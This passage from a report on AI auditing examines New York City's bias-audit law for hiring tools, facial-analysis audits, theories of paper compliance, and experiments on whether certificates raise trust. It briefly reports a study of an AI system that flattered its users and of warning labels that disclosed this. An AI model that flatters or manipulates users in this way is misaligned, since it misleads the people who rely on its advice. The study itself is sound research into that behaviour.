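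WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI relies on enforcing existing laws. No fine for a missing or faulty bias audit appears to have become public, though the department may have settled some cases quietly.

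### How employers responded

Most employers published no audit results. About ten weeks after enforcement of New York City's audit law began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find public results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports by November 2024, but had audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The rise in these counts partly reflects more thorough searching.

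*Null Compliance* found one employer that had dropped its tools in New York City and one that denied being covered, but nobody knows how many others did the same. Dropping a tool changes an employer's conduct but may not help applicants. They escape the tool's bias, if it had any, but recruiters may then reject the same people by instinct, leaving a gap that nobody is required to calculate. An employer can also keep using the tool and change only its description, and outsiders will see the same missing audit. For example, a new policy might give the score the same official weight as two other factors, which takes the tool outside the city's definition, while recruiters go on interviewing whoever ranks highest.

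Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law for *Auditing Work* and concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool, and companies, vendors and auditors had to work out for themselves what the rest of the law meant. Some auditors also struggled to get data. The interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they do show that defiance was not the only reason so few companies published audits.

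Money probably mattered as well. Suppose a bias audit costs $30,000 and an employer without one uses its tool for 200 days. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, the fine would be $300,000, so the audit is cheaper only if the chance of being fined is above 10%. At $500 a day, the chance would have to be above 30%. While the department depended on complaints, an employer that had published nothing faced a chance much lower than 10%. Publishing a low ratio also adds the risk of a lawsuit.

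The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally protects such communications from disclosure to the opposing side in a lawsuit. A confidential review may well lead an employer to fix its tool, but it also means that some of the law's effects, good or bad, will never become public.

### A public audit that companies acted on

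Companies have sometimes corrected a product soon after an audit exposed its faults. The best-known example involves software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported that all three made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men.

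For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs in August 2018 through the three companies' new versions and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Product | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error rate for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
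| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to what IBM's and Megvii's had been before the audit exposed them.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the Gujarat experiment. The researchers did not choose the three named companies at random, and those companies may have had more money or more interest in fixing the problem. There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much those two improved without being named. Five companies is also a very small sample. Even if naming had no effect, three companies picked at random would be the three best performers one time in ten. Finally, the companies knew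 about the test photographs, or at least the kind of photograph, and could have improved more on those than on faces in general.

The audit still probably had some effect, because the changes were large and fast. Routine updates are unlikely to explain a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% in a little over a year, particularly when each company improved most for the group the audit had singled out.

Amazon objected that the second audit had tested an outdated version of its software, and had tested how well it guessed gender, whereas police use it to match faces. Dozens of AI researchers publicly defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling the product to police. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police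 departments until a federal law governed it. The protests were the immediate cause, though campaigners had been citing the audits for two years. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its feature for guessing gender.

No law required either face-analysis audit. Outsiders chose the companies and the test, gave the companies the results in advance so they could respond, and published figures that anyone could compare. Each company had made the product that failed and could fix it. Under New York's law, an employer picks the auditor, posts the result on its own website, and may depend on a vendor for any repair. The face-analysis audits therefore show that public exposure can lead a company to change its product, but they are poor evidence that compulsory audits like New York's will do the same.

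### Two theories of paper compliance

Social scientists were explaining how organisations can satisfy auditors without changing their conduct well before anyone audited AI.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, examines the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. In Power's account, an auditor can rarely observe whether a hospital gives good care or a university teaches well, so the auditor checks whether the organisation has procedures for controlling quality. Organisations respond by producing records that an auditor can check. The result tends to be either what Power calls decoupling, in which a compliance office deals with the auditor while everyone else works as before, or what he calls colonisation, in which staff pursue whatever the auditor measures at the expense of the organisation's purpose. When a scandal shows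 that the audits missed something, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

Power's theory predicts that auditors of AI systems will check policies instead of results. It also predicts that where auditors do measure a result, companies will adjust that number and little else.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers reacted to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and *Working Law* (2016), she argued that these laws banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from company to company. Judges then began to treat these structures as a sign that an employer was fair. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011)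 found that this deference grew in US federal employment cases between 1965 and 1999, and that judges often deferred without examining whether the structures worked.

Edelman argued that such a structure, for example a complaint office, can be both symbolic and useful, and that its existence alone doesn't show whether it is useful. Her theory predicts that companies and their advisers will decide what a vague AI audit law means, audits and policies will then multiply, and regulators and courts will come to accept them as proof of fairness.

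### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors check procedures, not results (Power) | Most first-round auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act checked that paperwork on risks to society existed | New York's bias audits measure selection or scoring rates |
| Failure leads to more auditing (Power) | State auditors checked the city's checks of employers' audits, and recommended more reviews | Connecticut's new law requires notices but no bias audits |
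| Companies and advisers settle what the law means (Edelman) | New York employers decide whether they are covered | The city's rules fix the formula for the impact ratio |
| Visible compliance multiplies (Edelman) | Large platforms publish audit reports every year | Few New York employers have published an audit |
| Authorities accept it as proof (Edelman) | The city found one problem among 32 companies | State auditors found at least 17 among the same companies |

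Edelman's theory is strongest on the question of who defines the law. New York's rules let employers judge whether the law applies, and Cen and Alur point out that the auditor largely decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom helps explain how one audit could be based on random scores while others were based on real applicants.

Edelman's prediction that visible compliance multiplies failed in New York. Most employers there produced no compliance documents, so much of what happened was avoidance rather than "paper compliance". This matters for reform because a regulator can expose an empty audit by reading it closely, but has to search for a missing one. Her theory may still prove right about the employers that did publish audits, since advisers now tell their clients to keep an inventory, an annual audit and a file of notices.

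Courts have had little chance to defer to AI audits so far. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's law, whose rules for hiring tools take effect in October 2027, lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This could reward employers who test properly, but also those who commission a weak test and file it. Edelman's work suggests that the outcome will depend on whether judges examine the test or only note that it exists.

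Power's theory fits the platforms better than the employers. New York's audits, unusually, measure what a tool did to people, so his main criticism doesn't apply to them even when auditors do the arithmetic badly. Colonisation is still a risk, because an employer can pool its jobs until the ratio exceeds 0.8, which improves the audited number and nothing else. Nobody has shown how often employers do this, because readers of a published summary usually can't separate the jobs again.

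### Weak enforcement or a weak law?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that the failure of New York's law shows little about whether audits work, because the city hardly enforced it. The Comptroller's findings support this argument, as does Mayuga's account of a department with no new money and no expertise. Two other cases also support it. Meta met numerical targets for its housing advertisements under a court settlement, with an outside firm checking the figures, and plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when honest audits reached a regulator that could close them.

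Weak enforcement is a good explanation for the missing audits, but it does not explain why a published audit would change anything. The city never required employers to act on a low ratio, so more inspectors could not make them do so. Supporters can answer that lawsuits and bad press would follow if all employers published their audits, but so far too few have published to test this.

Edelman's theory also makes the two explanations harder to separate. She treats weak enforcement as one of the conditions that produce symbolic compliance, along with vague wording and a preference for procedures over results. By her account, a legislature that gives a new law to a department without funding it has chosen a symbolic law. That seems too fatalistic about New York, where the commissioner now responsible for the same law has more staff and a stated interest in algorithms, which shows that enforcement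 can change without a change in the text.

This change makes it possible to test the explanations, provided that researchers measure more than publication:

| If the city starts to inspect and fine employers | Weak enforcement was the main problem | The law's design was the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | Increase | Increase |
| Gaps between groups in the tools' decisions | Shrink | Stay about the same |

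Both explanations predict more published audits, so an increase would not show which is right. The second row would, but its figures can't come only from employers' own summaries, because an employer under pressure has more reason to choose flattering data.

The department could test whether inspections change what employers do by choosing whom to inspect at random. Suppose it identifies 400 employers that use covered tools, from vendors' customer lists for example, and inspects 200 of them. A year later, it demands the raw records of all 400 without warning and has one team calculate every ratio for each job. If 60% of the inspected employers have published an audit and only 10% of the others have, inspections lead employers to publish audits. If the typical gap between demographic groups is the same at inspected and uninspected employers, inspections have not narrowed it. The city would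 need clear authority to demand those records, and news of the inspections might prompt the other 200 employers to act, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

A comparison over time would be cheaper but less convincing. Researchers could send matched fictitious applications to the same companies' jobs in New York and in other cities, before and after the first fines. The Workday lawsuit and federal policy would affect both sets of jobs, so a change in New York alone would suggest that the city's enforcement caused it. But many companies use the same tool everywhere. If the fines led a company to fix its tool, applicants in Chicago would benefit equally, and the comparison would show no effect.

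New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how automated employment decision tools affect employees. To help show whether compulsory audits have changed what companies do, the study would also have to cover applicants the tools rejected and record which employers the department had inspected.

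## Whether audits raise consumer trust

New York City's audit law was supposed to work partly by informing job applicants. In theory, as Consumer Reports explains, they would read an employer's audit before applying, and employers would adopt less biased software to attract them. This requires audits to lead people to trust fair tools more than biased ones.

### Trust, use and deserved trust

Saying that one trusts a system is different from using it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, surveyed 1,919 US job seekers using five-point scales. Respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. Because people need jobs, their willingness to apply is weak evidence of trust.

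Trust is deserved when a system is as good as the person believes. Psychologists call it overtrust when people rely on a system more than its quality justifies, and undertrust when they rely on it less.

Trust can rise without people being any better protected. Suppose there are ten hiring tools, seven fair and three biased, and half of job seekers are willing to use each one. If all ten get a certificate and willingness rises to 70%, a survey will show a gain of 20 points, but biased tools will still account for 30% of use. If only the fair tools get the certificate, willingness might rise to 70% for them and fall to 30% for the others. The average gain would be only 8 points, but the biased tools' share of use would fall to 16%.

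### What people say they want

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Participants rated eight endings to the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…", and on average 83% agreed at least somewhat.

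Among the safeguards surveyed, assurance by an independent third party ranked last, with 74% of respondents saying it would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The figure was 84% both for monitoring the system's accuracy and reliability and for letting a human correct or challenge its output. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, overall agreement with these safeguards rose from 72% to 80% in two years.

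Respondents can easily agree, because every safeguard in the question sounds desirable and none has a stated drawback. The question also doesn't measure whether anyone would use the system. KPMG, which sells audits, helped fund the survey, although the university's researchers conducted it independently. The survey also found that 83% of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, and a compulsory audit can hardly reassure people who don't know it exists.

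Wang and colleagues made people choose. Each job seeker saw eight pairs of invented hiring systems and picked the one they would rather face. The researchers varied six features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen:

| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
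| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reconsiders rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The audit helped, but less than anything else on the list. That ranking makes sense from an applicant's point of view, because an audit compares groups and gives a wrongly rejected person no way to have the decision reconsidered. New York requires the audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide that process.

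Participants chose between imaginary systems and could not reject both. The descriptions stated only whether an audit was "available", not what it had found, so the experiment can't show how applicants would respond to a low impact ratio.

### Experiments with certificates

Studies have produced mixed results on whether certificates raise trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, but did less to ease worries about performance. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the issuing institution.

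A certificate from a well-known institution may still have little effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got a human adviser, and three got a program called FinBot. Of these three, one was told nothing about the program's quality, one was told it had a certificate from TÜV (a German testing body famous for its car inspections), and one was told it had been mathematically proven to work correctly.

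| FinBot's description | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The amounts varied so much between people that chance alone would typically produce a difference of about €3,900 between two groups of this size. A modest effect on investment is still possible, and the median was €15,000 higher with the proof than with the certificate or no information.

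The certificate may have had less effect because participants read that it did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, a caveat that a company's own advertising might leave out. The money was also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose.

Participants in Tausch and colleagues' study gave an investment's result much more weight than a certificate or proof, although five years of returns are weak evidence of an adviser's quality. The researchers told half the participants that their money had grown by 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had shrunk by 3% a year. On a seven-point scale, people rated their adviser's dependability at 4.9 after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, even though the researchers had named the market as one of the causes.

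Experience also outweighed certification in a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study, people who had not yet used the system gave it an average trust score of 3.53 if it was certified and 3.19 if it was not. They were also slightly less vigilant with the certified one. After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected trust, and the system's reliability mattered most. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

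Who issues the certificate probably matters too. OwnYourAI also summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, in which both groups preferred independent certifiers. Wischnewski and colleagues' result suggests independence is not enough if people don't know or trust the certifier. Few job applicants are likely to have heard of any of the firms that audit New York's hiring tools.

### Why a label can raise trust without improving a system

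A label can change what people believe about an AI system even when the system stays the same. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines that called AI in cars either "trustworthy" or "reliable". Calling it "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it made them see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

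People can also read too much into a label. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which consumers expected better products from online shops with a seal, although the seal covered only business and security practices. An applicant could similarly take "independently audited for bias" to mean that a tool is accurate or fair to disabled people, which New York's audits don't check.

How much a label should raise trust depends on how many bad systems carry it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people who judged loan applications, hotel reviews and pictures of possible skin cancers. In each of 30 rounds, participants could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

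Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests and failed in use. If six of the ten systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones have high scores, so a system with a high score is good four times out of six. The table gives the same calculation for each market in the experiment:

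| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system is good | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Expected accuracy of a system with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. In the worst market, someone who trusted a high score would therefore do worse than someone who ignored all the systems, even though the scores were informative.

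Participants who saw the scores chose better AI systems but did not use AI more often, so a survey of how often people used AI would not have shown the benefit. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when nearly all of them were bad.

People still trusted good systems too little when they had better information. Another 30 people in the worst market could see exactly which system was good, but they let it make only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than if they had always used it.

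The same reasoning applies to New York's audits. If a tool can be advertised as "independently audited" whatever its impact ratio, the label doesn't distinguish fair tools from biased ones and should not change anyone's opinion of the tool. At present, publishing an audit may be weak evidence of a good result, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it. If the city makes every covered employer publish, that signal will disappear, and applicants will have to look at the figures themselves.

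### When an audit reveals a fault

If the supermarket chain in the example publishes its impact ratio of 0.67, Black applicants for finance jobs should trust its tool less. That loss of trust is useful if they can apply elsewhere or ask for a human to read their application. But a rival with an equally biased tool and no published audit keeps its applicants' trust. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises honest companies, which is a good reason to make publication compulsory.

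A warning can also lower trust without changing what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A label that only identified the system as AI had no measurable effect. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its possible effects reduced trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced trust in its performance by 0.11, which is below the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The labels had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced people, and users felt just as well understood as before.

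That result is discouraging for audits that only publish a fault. However, the flattered users were already talking to the system when it influenced them, while a job applicant can read a notice before dealing with a hiring tool. In none of the experiments described here did job applicants see a failed bias audit, so it is unclear whether they would act on one.

### Finding and understanding an audit

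Most applicants will never see an audit, even when an employer has published one. The Cornell students who searched for New York's audits found them in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files. Consumer Reports says the students overwhelmingly found the search difficult, slow and frustrating, even though they knew what they were looking for. An ordinary job seeker may not know.

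An applicant who finds the audit then has to interpret it. For example, the chain's pooled ratio of 0.95 combines two kinds of job, and it would mislead a Black applicant for a finance job who didn't know that. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, worried that technical measures would overwhelm ordinary users.

The chain could put the important facts in the job advertisement itself:

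> Last year our software selected 30 of every 100 Black applicants for finance jobs and 45 of every 100 white applicants. An outside firm checked these figures in January. You can ask for a person to read your application.

This notice uses counts instead of ratios, covers the job in question and gives the applicant something to do. It can link to the full audit for journalists and researchers. No published experiment appears to test whether job applicants understand New York's real audit notices, or whether a plainer version would help.

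### Deserved trust or false assurance

One reason for audits is that ordinary people can't check an AI system themselves. Erlei and colleagues' experiment shows that even incomplete information can steer people away from bad systems when money is at stake. They also cite evidence that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones, and that published ratings changed which health insurance plans people joined. If AI audits worked the same way, trust would rise because the available systems had improved.

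This argument is weaker for hiring than for restaurants. A diner sees the grade at the door and can easily eat elsewhere, but a job applicant may have few other openings. Publishing results can also encourage companies to manipulate them. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in health care led to "risk selection", in which providers favour patients who are likely to do well.

Critics argue that audits can make people trust systems that don't deserve it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that AI companies may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. A certificate can then make people less careful. This happened at first in the bacteria experiment, but people soon learned from experience how reliable the system was. Rejected job applicants get no such experience, so misplaced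 trust in a hiring tool could last much longer.

The critics have the better argument about New York's present audits. The law sets no passing score, and at least one auditor gave a "pass" to testing whose published figures contradict each other. The case for audits is stronger where a system that fails cannot carry the label and someone rechecks the auditor's work. New York's audits have probably not given many people false assurance, though, because so few applicants see them.

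The largest gap is the lack of evidence from real markets. None of the studies described here measures whether people apply for more jobs, take out more loans or accept more medical advice after reading a genuine audit. A job platform could test the effect on applications by showing an audit notice to a random half of the visitors to each advertisement and counting who applies. If about 10% of visitors normally apply, the platform would need roughly 14,000 visitors in each half to have a good chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. The test would have to include employers with good audit results and employers with bad ones, because if applications rose equally for both, the notices would be raising trust without helping anyone tell a fair tool from a biased one.
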